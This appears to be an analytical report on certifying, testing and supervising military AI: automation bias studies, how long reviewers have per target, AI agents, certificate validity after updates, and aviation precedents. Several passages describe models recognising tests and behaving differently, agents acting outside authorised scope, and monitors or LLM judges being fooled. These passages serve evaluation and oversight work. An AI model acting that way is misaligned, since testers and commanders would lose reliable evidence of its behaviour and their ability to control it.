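Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. If training works the same way, a one-day course could make analysts rely more on the drone model.

The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. Among people who had done best during practice, about 20% switched after advice from an AI with the first description and 16% after advice from an AI with the second. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

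That result matters for certification, because a certificate is also a statement that somebody has tested the system. Analysts who hear just that the drone model is "certified" might check its flags less carefully, even if the certificate covers only traffic at junctions. Extra trust would be reasonable if the tests had covered the analysts' mission. A force should therefore either tell analysts which conditions the tests covered or not mention the certificate.

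In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for practice scores and other differences, were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

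The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and such trust is sensible if the description is accurate. It also means that future officers may be particularly responsive to a certificate, even a misleading one.

Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure may be too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). In that case, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

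The study gives some reason for optimism, but it can't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets volunteered and took part in 2025, three years after the public did. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no alert. Omission may be the greater danger with the drone model, because an analyst who trusts the flags may stop looking at the rest of the picture.

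Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Improving a model can therefore weaken people's control over it. Suppose the drone model is wrong in 10% of its flags and the analysts catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all flags are wrong and uncaught. An update cuts the model's errors to 2% of flags, but the analysts relax and catch only a fifth of them. Now 1.6% of flags are wrong and uncaught, a drop of only 20%, even though the model makes 80% fewer errors.

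### How much time does an operator have?

Even a well-trained analyst with a working button needs time to think, and there may be little of it. War on the Rocks reports that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. One person reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target, and ten people working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes.

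This calculation is hypothetical because the actual staffing is not public. Kahn and colleagues say that before 2026, an Army corps with 20 staff using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Splitting 20 people into two 12-hour shifts would put ten on duty at a time, but nobody has reported that Central Command worked this way.

The figure of 1,000 targets is also somewhat uncertain. War on the Rocks refers to targets generated and prioritised, while CSIS gives a similar number for targets struck, and both may rely on the same official statements. Armed forces also usually prepare many targets before a war begins, so staff may have reviewed some of these over weeks.

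War on the Rocks gives three other rates, which lead to very different time budgets:

| Rate | Time per item with one reviewer | With ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day, as Project Maven claims | 17 seconds | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, officials' goal for Maven | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

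A person would be "in the loop" whether the reviewer had fourteen minutes or 3.6 seconds. Fourteen minutes could be enough to look at recent pictures and check a map for schools, but in 3.6 seconds the reviewer could do little more than read the label and click.

But output alone can't show how carefully people checked. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. A force that wants others to believe that people control its AI could publish how long its reviewers spend on each target and how many they reject.

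### What AI agents change

An image model makes one kind of output, which an analyst can check against the picture. AI agents work through many steps and may pass some of them to other agents. In June 2026, according to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

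Suppose an officer asks such a system how to block a supply road. One agent asks another to estimate the traffic, and the second agent uses an outdated map. The officer receives three plausible plans but doesn't see the map. To find the error, she would have to retrace the agents' work, which would use up the time they were supposed to save.

Richard and colleagues argue that agents make oversight harder because their workings are opaque and their behaviour can change as they accumulate memory. When agents delegate to each other, errors also spread faster, which leaves people less time to intervene. Richard and colleagues treat the ability to supervise a system as a property of the operator and the system together, and do not assess it because that would require experiments on people. The Department of Defense likewise says that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are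 not yet comprehensive or mature.

Agents are also harder to stop cleanly. When the analyst pauses the drone model, it produces no more flags. An agent may already have sent a request for fuel or changed a shared database, and stopping it doesn't undo either. TS 8200 warns in general terms that some side effects of changing a system's state are irreversible. A test of an agent's off switch should therefore continue until somebody has found and dealt with everything the agent had already started.

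In 2026, developers reported that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Richard and colleagues see the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their evaluation programmes that July as a sign that AI testing in general is still largely ad hoc. A certifier could not assume that an agent would stay within its limits just because its instructions describe them.

### When a model recognises a test

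Testers can learn whether an agent will stay within its limits only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tests measured emissions accurately, but in a mode the cars rarely used on the road.

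Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often look artificial, and the model's training data may include descriptions of them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that can do this won't necessarily behave worse in real use, but testers can't assume that it will behave as well there as it did in tests.

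Trials can give much weaker evidence if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent stays within its limits in all 3,000 trials. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognised 90% of these, only about 300 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. They would support a claim of at most one violation in 100, rather than one in 1,000. If it recognised every test, the trials would give no evidence about its behaviour in service. Testers usually don't know how many tests the agent recognised, so they can't correct the figure, but they can make the trials look more like real work, for example by replaying recorded missions.

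The drone model is much less likely to have this problem. It returns the same boxes for the same picture whether it is in a test or on a mission, and it does not reason about why somebody has shown it the picture. It may still perform differently on a test range, but only because the pictures there are different.

The analysts can recognise a test, though, and will probably check every flag when an inspector is in the room. Airports deal with this by occasionally inserting a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray images that screeners see during ordinary shifts. A force could plant wrong flags in the same way, as long as it removed them before the targeting staff could act on them.

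If analysts caught all of 59 planted errors, the force could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. The test would take only about 25 hours of watching, at four flags a minute with one planted error in every 100 flags. The result would apply only to similar analysts at that workload, so a unit that later received 40 flags a minute would have to repeat the test.

### Can hard limits make control easier to prove?

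Many engineers would reply that control doesn't have to depend on an alert person. They can build a narrow system that is physically unable to do certain things, and then show that the limit works. For example, an unarmed drone cannot fire, whatever commands its software issues, and a drone with fuel for 40 minutes cannot fly all night.

Software can also impose limits. The Department of Defense recommends "runtime assurance", in which a simple monitor watches a more complex component and takes over if that component is about to break a rule. For example, the monitor might turn the drone back whenever it approaches a border. Engineers can keep the monitor's code separate from the AI model. If the code is simple enough, they can prove mathematically that it will give the right command for every position, without needing to understand the model. Richard and colleagues think narrow claims based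 on such limits could remain supportable even for AI agents, if the methods mature.

This is a good reply, and nearly sufficient for some systems. A certifier could reasonably confirm that a drone will not cross a set boundary, provided it also tested what happens when an enemy jams or fakes the drone's satellite navigation. That certificate would be useful to both an army and a civilian operator, because the boundary rule is the same for both.

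But engineers can build a limit only for something they can define and measure. They can specify a border with coordinates, but they have no equivalent rule for "do not flag civilian vehicles", because enforcing it would require identifying which vehicles are civilian, which is the task the model was built to do. The limit may also have a drawback. Capping the drone model at four flags a minute would give each of two analysts 30 seconds per flag instead of three seconds, but on a busy road the cap would delay or drop some flags, and one of those could be for a missile launcher.

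Someone also has to be able to lift most limits on a military system, because one that could never fire or cross a border would often be useless. The Patriot launchers could not fire while on standby, but an officer lifted that limit without realising what would happen next.

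## How long does a certificate stay valid when the system changes?

A certifier confirms in March that the drone turns back at a border. In April the company updates how the software reads the drone's position. The drone probably still turns back, but nobody has tested this version. Strictly speaking, a product certificate lapses with every update because it covers only one version. Companies update software constantly and most updates do no harm, so a buyer needs some way to tell which changes matter. For an armed force, test results can also go out of date while the software stays the same.

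### What can change

| What changes | Example | Is the certified version still in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company retrains the drone model on pictures of snow | No |
| Prompts, settings and tools | Staff lower the confidence at which the model flags a vehicle, or give an AI agent a new database | No, even if the model file is the same |
| Connected systems | The force replaces the map software that receives the flags | The model is, but the system as a whole isn't |
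| Stored memory | An agent carries last week's conclusions into this week's work | On paper yes, though it may behave differently |
| Mission | The unit moves from open roads to a town | Yes, in conditions the tests may not have covered |
| Enemy | The other side prints patterns on its nets | Yes, against an opponent the testers never saw |

A buyer can detect changed weights by computing a fingerprint of the model file and comparing it with the certified version's. The two would almost certainly differ if even one number in the file had changed. The fingerprint doesn't cover the confidence setting or the map software, so somebody has to record those too for the buyer to detect changes in them. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the buyer has no file to check and has to rely on what the company says.

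A fingerprint doesn't help when the mission or the enemy changes, because the version in use is still the certified one. Memory is the most awkward case. The drone model doesn't have this problem because it remembers nothing between pictures, but agents are often bought for their memory.

### What ordinary tests assume

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, the August 2026 paper on assurance cases for agents, is mostly about this kind of change. Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, sorted them into four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

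For example, in one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships around a naval task group. It decides for itself which radars, aircraft and underwater sensors to consult, and it maintains the picture across watch changes. In another, an agent works over many sessions to turn a commander's objective into campaign options, handing parts of the work to subagents that model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection.

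Three of the assumptions concern whether testers can describe the system in advance, which Richard and colleagues call specifiability. First, testers assume that behaviour falls into classes, so that one test can stand for many. This works for the drone model, because one lorry on an open road is much like another. An agent, however, assembles its own sequence of steps. Two similar requests can lead to very different sequences, and a sensible final answer can hide an unsafe step. Second, testers assume that they know the inputs. If they simulate bad weather to test the naval agent, it may consult different sensors, and they can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors changed the result. Third, they assume that the system's connections are fixed before deployment, but an agent may gain tools, databases and subagents afterwards.

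The next group, stability, also contains three assumptions. The first is that repeated trials are comparable. Each step of the planning agent's work feeds the next, so small differences grow, and two staffs who give it the same problem can receive different plans even if neither made a mistake. The second is that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. The naval agent passes on its own inferences mixed in with the sensor reports, so the relieving officer may take the agent's earlier guess about a fishing boat as fact. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing triggers a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would solve this, but then it couldn't carry its picture of the situation from one watch to the next.

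The last assumption in this group is that the objective stays fixed, but the planning agent changes its priorities as new intelligence arrives. It can make the same change of plan because it responded sensibly to that intelligence or because it misunderstood the commander, and no accepted test distinguishes the two cases.

Composability is the assumption that test results for a system's parts are evidence about the whole system. The supply, strike and collection subagents may each return a sound answer based on a different timetable, and the contradiction appears only when the planning agent combines them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The figure doesn't carry over to a military planner, because the experiment was a deliberate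 attack on chatbot-style models, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe.

The one assumption in the remaining group, supervisability, is that a person can act as a check on the system. Richard and colleagues explain why agents make this assumption harder to satisfy, but leave others to assess whether it holds.

The drone model satisfies most of these assumptions. Its certificate goes out of date when somebody updates the model or its surroundings change, whereas an agent's certificate can go out of date simply because the agent has been running.

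### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim about an agent, such as "this planning system is reliable", but they derive ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support.

| Claim | What testers would need to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | An enemy won't keep to the stated conditions |
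| Correct steps | Testers can spot an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine | Nobody can list every correct way to plan a campaign |
| Enforced limits | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Somebody has to state the rules precisely |
| Discrimination | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | A good average can hide unstable cases |
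| Diagnosis | They can find what caused the change, and judge whether it was warranted | Logs show what the agent used, but not which item mattered |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that relied on the error, in time | Harm can occur before every copy is updated |
| Composition | Differences between the parts and the whole are measured and explained | Every new agent reopens the question |
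| Interfaces | Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Agents write the messages as they go |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace a failure to its source and follow its spread | Checks catch malformed messages more easily than false ones |
| Emergence | Testers detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | The warning thresholds are unproven |

They consider four things recoverable if the methods mature: bounded missions, correct steps, enforced limits and a measured range of variation between runs. Measuring that variation is only part of the discrimination claim, but much else depends on it. In an analysis they cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A tester who ran each design once could easily have picked the wrong one.

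Testing an agent's individual steps is hard because somebody has to read them. Developers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues report that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such judges to explore and sort cases, not to certify systems, which seems right when an enemy might influence what the agent writes.

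These findings come from a review of documents and a dozen interviews with people the researchers knew. The researchers tested no agents, and most of the literature they used is older than military agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and public documents contain little about informal practice. The paper is therefore good evidence that the published methods have a gap, but much weaker evidence about how often that gap would affect a real agent.

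### Thirty days and eighteen months

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made this a primary criterion in future purchases, so a company that updates slowly may lose the contract. He listed network authorisations, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove.

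War on the Rocks attributes a one-month mandate to NSPM-11 as well, but the text the White House published calls only for advanced models "without delay". It also bars companies from materially modifying a system without government approval but doesn't define "materially". If new models arrive monthly, officials will have to either approve a material change every month or decide that a new model doesn't count as a material change.

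Approval has been much slower than this. According to War on the Rocks, a single authorisation to operate on a military network can take 12 to 18 months. A vendor that released a model every two months would have released six to nine newer ones by then. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has put the wait at up to two years and acknowledged that models may be outdated before anyone can use them (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

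Civilian certifiers aren't much better able to keep up with system changes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor returns once a year. CAICT ran the first batch of its 2026 safety evaluations in June and July, so a company that changed its model in August would presumably have to wait for a later round, perhaps half a year away.

The Pentagon hasn't always kept to its own pace either. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's portal for AI assistants in early July. It arrived on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Adding a new vendor probably takes longer than updating an existing vendor's model, so later models may arrive faster.

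Edwards reports that by the summer the portal's users had also built more than 100,000 custom agents. If each agent has its own instructions, each would count as a separate version under a product certificate. Testing every agent for one hour would take 50 people a year. Most of these agents presumably summarise documents and draft emails and don't need testing, but somebody still has to find the few that do.

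### Faster approval of what?

The main reform is continuous authorisation. Officials approve the platform and the automated pipeline that build and check the software, then monitor the results, instead of approving each finished product. The U.S. Army (2024) began setting criteria for this in a December memo. Continuous authorisation resembles a management-system certificate, but it is an important improvement because the checks run on every version of the product.

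Those checks mostly concern code. The U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) requires a pipeline to verify outside components, scan for security weaknesses and look for passwords left in the files. The pipeline must also support unit tests, automatic tests of individual pieces of code, and enforce code coverage, the share of the code that those tests run.

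A buyer can learn very little about a neural network from code coverage. The drone model runs essentially the same code on every picture, whether or not it finds the lorry, so testing it on one photograph of an empty field could produce nearly full coverage.

The Army got much faster at this kind of check in 2026. In an Army news story, *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026), a team at Army Cyber Command says its platform has cut approval from months to a couple of hours. Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Army was almost ready to use continuous authorisation for its applications. Congress has written both continuous authorisation and reciprocity into law. Under reciprocity, one service accepts another's approval, but War on the Rocks calls it "largely aspirational".

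Project Gatekeeper, which the Army opened on 23 October, extends the idea to companies that don't yet have a contract. A company submits its code, and automated tools test it against Army standards in an isolated environment. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. The Army also plans to add leading AI models to strengthen the security tools and help decide which faults to fix first. GovCIO Media's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform* describes instant feedback and risk assessments for developers.

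These accounts describe the Army using AI to help check code, but they don't describe any test of how a submitted AI model behaves. Gatekeeper addresses a real bottleneck in security approval, and David Wright, chief architect at the Army's Software and Innovation Center, says the idea is not to lessen the security requirements. However, if security approval takes an hour and test flights take 100 days, the flights become the obvious delay, and a busy programme manager may treat the green check mark as the whole approval.

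A developer could add a unit test of the drone model's behaviour to the same pipeline. The test would run each new version on 1,000 stored clips and block the release if the model missed too many lorries. The force would have to supply the clips and decide how many misses to allow. The Pentagon currently relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, according to War on the Rocks.

### Ways to keep the evidence current

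The cheapest remedy is to freeze the version, so that the old test results still describe the software in use. But the force also keeps every fault in it, including security holes, and an enemy who learns how to fool the model can go on doing so. For an agent, Richard and colleagues suggest freezing the parts that act and letting only the memory change. Another option is to keep a frozen copy of the certified agent and periodically give it a sample of the live inputs. If the copy and the working agent start to disagree, the working agent has changed. The force has to run two systems and pay people to study the disagreements, because the comparison won't show which agent is right.

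A force that wants updates can agree in advance which tests each kind of change needs. American regulators already let medical device makers do this, through plans that pre-authorise a limited range of modifications. Richard and colleagues count setting the thresholds among the main unsolved problems. Testers never finish if the thresholds are strict, but small losses add up if they are loose. Ten updates that each lowered the detection rate by one percentage point would take the drone model from finding 95 lorries in 100 to finding 85. The force can prevent this by comparing every update with the version it originally certified, rather than with the previous update.

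Thresholds work only for changes that somebody notices. An expiry date also covers unnoticed changes, such as an agent's growing memory or an enemy's new nets. The drawback is that the force will sometimes retest a system that was fine, or a certificate will expire during a campaign and the commander will have to give up the tool or ignore the date. Richard and colleagues prefer expiry conditions with a named owner. For the drone model, "until the first snow" is a better limit than "until 31 December", provided somebody is responsible for acting on it.

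Monitoring a system in use can catch problems that the tests missed, but it takes up the time of people who have other work. Richard and colleagues warn that monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour can adjust to a slow decline without raising an alarm, and they propose adding a fixed reference. The Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI encourages real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's October review, told KJZZ that the guidance is a memo rather than a department instruction. That may help explain why some project officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

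Staged deployment, in which a few units get the new version first, limits the damage from a bad update, but it also delays good updates and puts the risk on the units that go first. It is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one lorry in 1,000 and the first units encounter 200 lorries in total, there is an 82% chance that the fault will not appear at this stage.

### Retraining the drone model

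Winter comes, the drone model starts missing lorries in snow, and the company retrains it on several thousand snowy pictures. The weights are new, so the old certificate no longer covers the model. The retraining may also have made it worse at something it used to do well, a common problem with neural networks. (The figures here are invented.)

The force can reuse video from earlier passes instead of starting again from nothing. If it kept 1,000 passes, at 20 seconds each, the drone's onboard computer can run both versions on all of them in under six hours. The old version misses 20 lorries and the new one misses 15. The new version finds 13 that the old one missed, and misses 8 that the old one found. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, so the testers can't yet say that the new version is better on the old conditions. They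 should look at the 8 new misses one by one. If five of them are missile launchers, the force should reject the update, however few lorries it misses in total.

This comparison works only if the company has never had the video, since it could otherwise train the model to do well on it. The comparison also doesn't test how the model performs in snow, which requires new flights. Checking that the model finds 95 lorries in 100 would take 200 passes, or about a week of flying. Supporting a claim that it misses only one in 1,000 would take 3,000 passes over 100 days, and the snow may have melted by then.

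For the next two weeks, the new version processes video from real missions without showing its flags to the targeting staff, and analysts examine the places where the two versions disagree. One unit then gets the new version, with a quick way to return to the old one. After that, analysts regularly search a random sample of the video, including stretches with no flags, until they have found 100 lorries, and count how many the model missed. If the model normally misses 2%, an alarm set at six or more misses would go off falsely in about one sample in 65. If the miss rate had risen to 10%, the same alarm would detect the increase 94% of the time. The analysts will also overlook some well-hidden lorries, so the true miss rate will be somewhat higher than the sample suggests.

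The force could then write the certificate to expire at the thaw, when the camera or height changes, or at the sixth miss in one sample, whichever comes first. It could also name in the certificate the officer who must withdraw the model at that point.

The snow flights and the silent trial together take three weeks. If the company delivered a retrained model every 30 days and the force accepted each one, every version would have about nine days in service before its replacement arrived. The force would do better to skip most updates and take one when the sampling shows a problem or the company has fixed an important fault.

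## What would a civilian scheme need to add?

Armed forces already rely on civilian certificates for some of their most important equipment. The US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker is based on the Boeing 767 airliner, and the US Navy's submarine-hunting P-8 is based on the 737. American defence and intelligence agencies also buy firewalls and encryption products that commercial laboratories have tested. These arrangements work because a military authority knows which checks the civilian certifier has done and carries out the others itself. An AI scheme would have to give the authority enough information to do the same.

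### From airliner to tanker

GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) describes how Boeing converted the 767 in two stages. Boeing first added a cargo door, new fuel tanks and a flight-deck display from the 787 to make a non-military aircraft called the 767-2C. It then added the military systems in a separate facility. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, certified the first stage in December 2017 and the second in September 2018. Boeing (2018) said these certificates covered most of the jet, but that the FAA could not certify every military function. The Air Force therefore had to approve the aircraft too. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, operational crews could not fly the tanker without both approvals.

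Under the U.S. Air Force bulletin *Commercial Derivative Aircraft Airworthiness* (2021), the service accepts a civil certificate when the planned configuration, use and operating environment are consistent with it. It examines everything else against military criteria. Engineers must draw the boundary between the two, called the "seam", function by function, or each side may wrongly assume that the other has checked something. The Air Force may also need to re-examine FAA-approved parts if the military use affects them.

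The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures For Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2015) sets out four levels of approval. Full approval is the same approval an airline would get. Under limited approval, the FAA accepts the equipment and its installation but restricts its operation. For "safe carriage", it checks only that the equipment is harmless on board when switched off and disconnected. For "provisions only", it approves the mounts, wiring and power for something the military will install later. The FAA generally won't certify guns, missiles, bombing systems or jammers, so the Navy has to approve the P-8's torpedoes itself.

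These certificates established that the tanker was airworthy, but not that it was ready for its job. The Air Force had told Boeing to seek civil approval even for the boom, the rigid tube that delivers the fuel, and the FAA's second certificate covered the refuelling equipment. Yet the first tanker that the Air Force accepted, in January 2019, had critical deficiencies in the boom and in the cameras and display that operators use to guide it. These deficiencies could lead to damage that made a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The Air Force withheld 20% of the payment for each tanker and restricted some refuelling in the meantime. Three years later, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022), operators still could not use the vision system for every refuelling mission.

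### Security products and their assumptions

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, works in a similar way. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the American scheme. Since 2002, US policy has required commercial security products to pass an evaluation before agencies use them in national-security systems. Experts from government and industry write the requirements for each type of product, such as a firewall. A private laboratory then tests one version in stated settings, and the scheme publishes a summary that includes assumptions about where and how people will use the product.

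Buyers need to read those assumptions. In October 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at a fairly demanding level, but the requirements assumed well-managed computers and users who were not hostile. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, objected that these assumptions hardly fit a computer connected to the internet. Ten months later the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP.

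When agencies use commercial products to protect classified data, the NSA also requires two independent layers of encryption, so that a fault in one product doesn't expose the data. An army could try the same with two detectors. If each missed one lorry in 20 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 400. But a printed net that hides a lorry from one detector will often hide it from the other too.

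For both the tanker and the firewall, the certified item stays the same unless somebody records a change, and its intended use is written down. The military buyer can also see the evidence, and an authority with its own engineers examines whatever the certificate leaves out.

### The 737 MAX

A certificate is much weaker when the certifier knows little beyond what the developer tells it. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

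The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Boeing designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the US transport department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

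Regulators had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades on earlier airliners, and they could hardly do without this help. The worse problem was that the FAA depended on Boeing to point out which changes mattered. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker also has a version of MCAS, but it compares two sensors. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Air Force reviewed its own procedures and training instead of relying on Boeing and the FAA.

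### Does AI meet the same conditions?

An armed force can freeze the drone model, but not a language model that a vendor runs or an agent that accumulates memory. The traffic certificate also declares a use, but the force could not accept it under the Air Force's rule for aircraft, because the certified configuration, use and environment all differ from those of the military deployment.

Access to the evidence depends on the contract. The Air Force tells its programme offices to secure access to the FAA-approved data they will need, because without it they can't check the gap between civilian certification and military use. An army that buys the traffic model off the shelf has no such right to the data. It may also struggle to find an authority that will examine the gap. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems doesn't cover decision aids or commercial systems not intended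 for military use, so it arguably excludes the traffic model on both grounds.

Neural networks also cannot be divided into civilian and military parts the way an aircraft can. A tanker's wing carries its load in much the same way as an airliner's, so engineers can treat the refuelling equipment as a separate addition. In the drone model, the same network that recognises buses at junctions has to recognise launchers under trees.

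The checks that carry over mostly concern things around the network, such as where the training pictures came from, what software the model depends on and whether it stops on command. Something like "safe carriage" would suit the drone's onboard computer quite well. A civilian certifier could confirm, with the model switched off, that the computer won't fall off or catch fire.

### What the certificate should state

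A certifier should describe the **operating conditions** it tested in terms a buyer can measure. de Cacqueray and colleagues do this in another of their hypothetical cases, a tanker whose cameras find the aircraft it is about to refuel. Their system has to recognise F-15s and F-16s over sea and desert, on clear and cloudy mornings and afternoons, so a B-52 at night is clearly outside the claim.

The traffic certificate could similarly give the length, in pixels, of the smallest vehicle in the test. Suppose that vehicle was 60 pixels long. An eight-metre lorry is 80 pixels long if each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, but only 20 pixels long if the drone flies higher and each pixel covers 40 centimetres. The force would know, without flying the drone, that the results don't apply at the greater height.

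A scheme should also give the buyer the results behind a pass: the number of trials, misses and false flags in each condition, a range for the true error rates, and the pictures the model got wrong. De Cacqueray and colleagues label every picture with the time of day, the terrain and whether it contains a decoy, so that testers can report each condition separately.

The certifier should also disclose failed attempts. A model that misses one vehicle in 20 has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. If the company submits ten versions that are no better, and each is tested on new pictures, at least one has a 40% chance of passing. US law similarly requires companies to register many drug trials, so that they cannot hide the disappointing ones. A certifier could register each attempt before the test begins.

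### Who should test, and with what

After the 737 MAX, a buyer will want **independent tests that somebody else can repeat**. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that independence depends heavily on who pays. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Because the researchers made these changes together, they could not say which mattered most, but an AI scheme could adopt all of them.

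The laboratory also needs test pictures the developer has never had. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that a Pentagon manual already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. A civilian certifier could adopt the same rule, publish its full procedure, and lend the pictures to a second laboratory to repeat part of the test.

A military user also needs **hostile testing with military data**. Civilian specialists can attack the drone model with printed patches, but only armed forces and their suppliers are likely to have recent pictures of enemy decoys or access to infrared jammers, and they won't want to send these to a civilian laboratory. It would be easier for testers with security clearance to run a copy of the model in a military facility and add their results to the file.

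Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, argues that the Pentagon itself is wrong to separate its rules for testing AI performance from its rules for AI security, because a model could do well in performance tests and still be easy to attack. He would require adversarial testing in every AI model's evaluation.

**Trials with operators** are also mainly a job for the force, since a civilian certifier has no targeting staff to observe. The certifier can still record its assumptions about operators. Boeing's four seconds was such an assumption, and it should have been tested with ordinary crews. If the traffic company claims that users can correct the model's mistakes, the certificate should give the number of flags per minute at which they are supposed to be able to do so. The force could then compare that number with its own analysts' workload.

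### After the certificate

Aviation has a good tool for **change control**. When a manufacturer delivers a military version of a civil aircraft, it lists every deviation from the certified design on a standard FAA form. A military representative signs the form, accepting responsibility for judging whether the aircraft is airworthy with those deviations. If the aircraft departs so far from the certified design that the FAA removes its certificate, the Air Force has to reassess it against the Air Force's own criteria.

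For the drone model, the form might list a smaller version of the network, a new camera and a lower confidence setting. It would also name an official, who couldn't later claim not to have known about these changes. The certificate would also need an expiry condition and a monitoring plan.

**Incident reporting** should run in both directions. Holders of FAA design approvals must report certain failures, including those on military versions, and the FAA also encourages military operators to report problems. Armed forces often fly a large share of a given aircraft type, sometimes on harder missions, so they may find a weakness first. When the FAA orders a repair, civil operators must comply, and the military generally does too, though it may decide not to if the mission is urgent enough.

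Users of an AI model have no comparable system for learning about faults that other users find. If the traffic model began missing white vans in one city, the traffic authority would complain to the company, and the army might never hear about it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to every customer. A certifier could keep a register of faults and notify everyone who has the affected version. The army may be unwilling to say where its drones failed, but it could still report that a version loses track of vehicles in fog.

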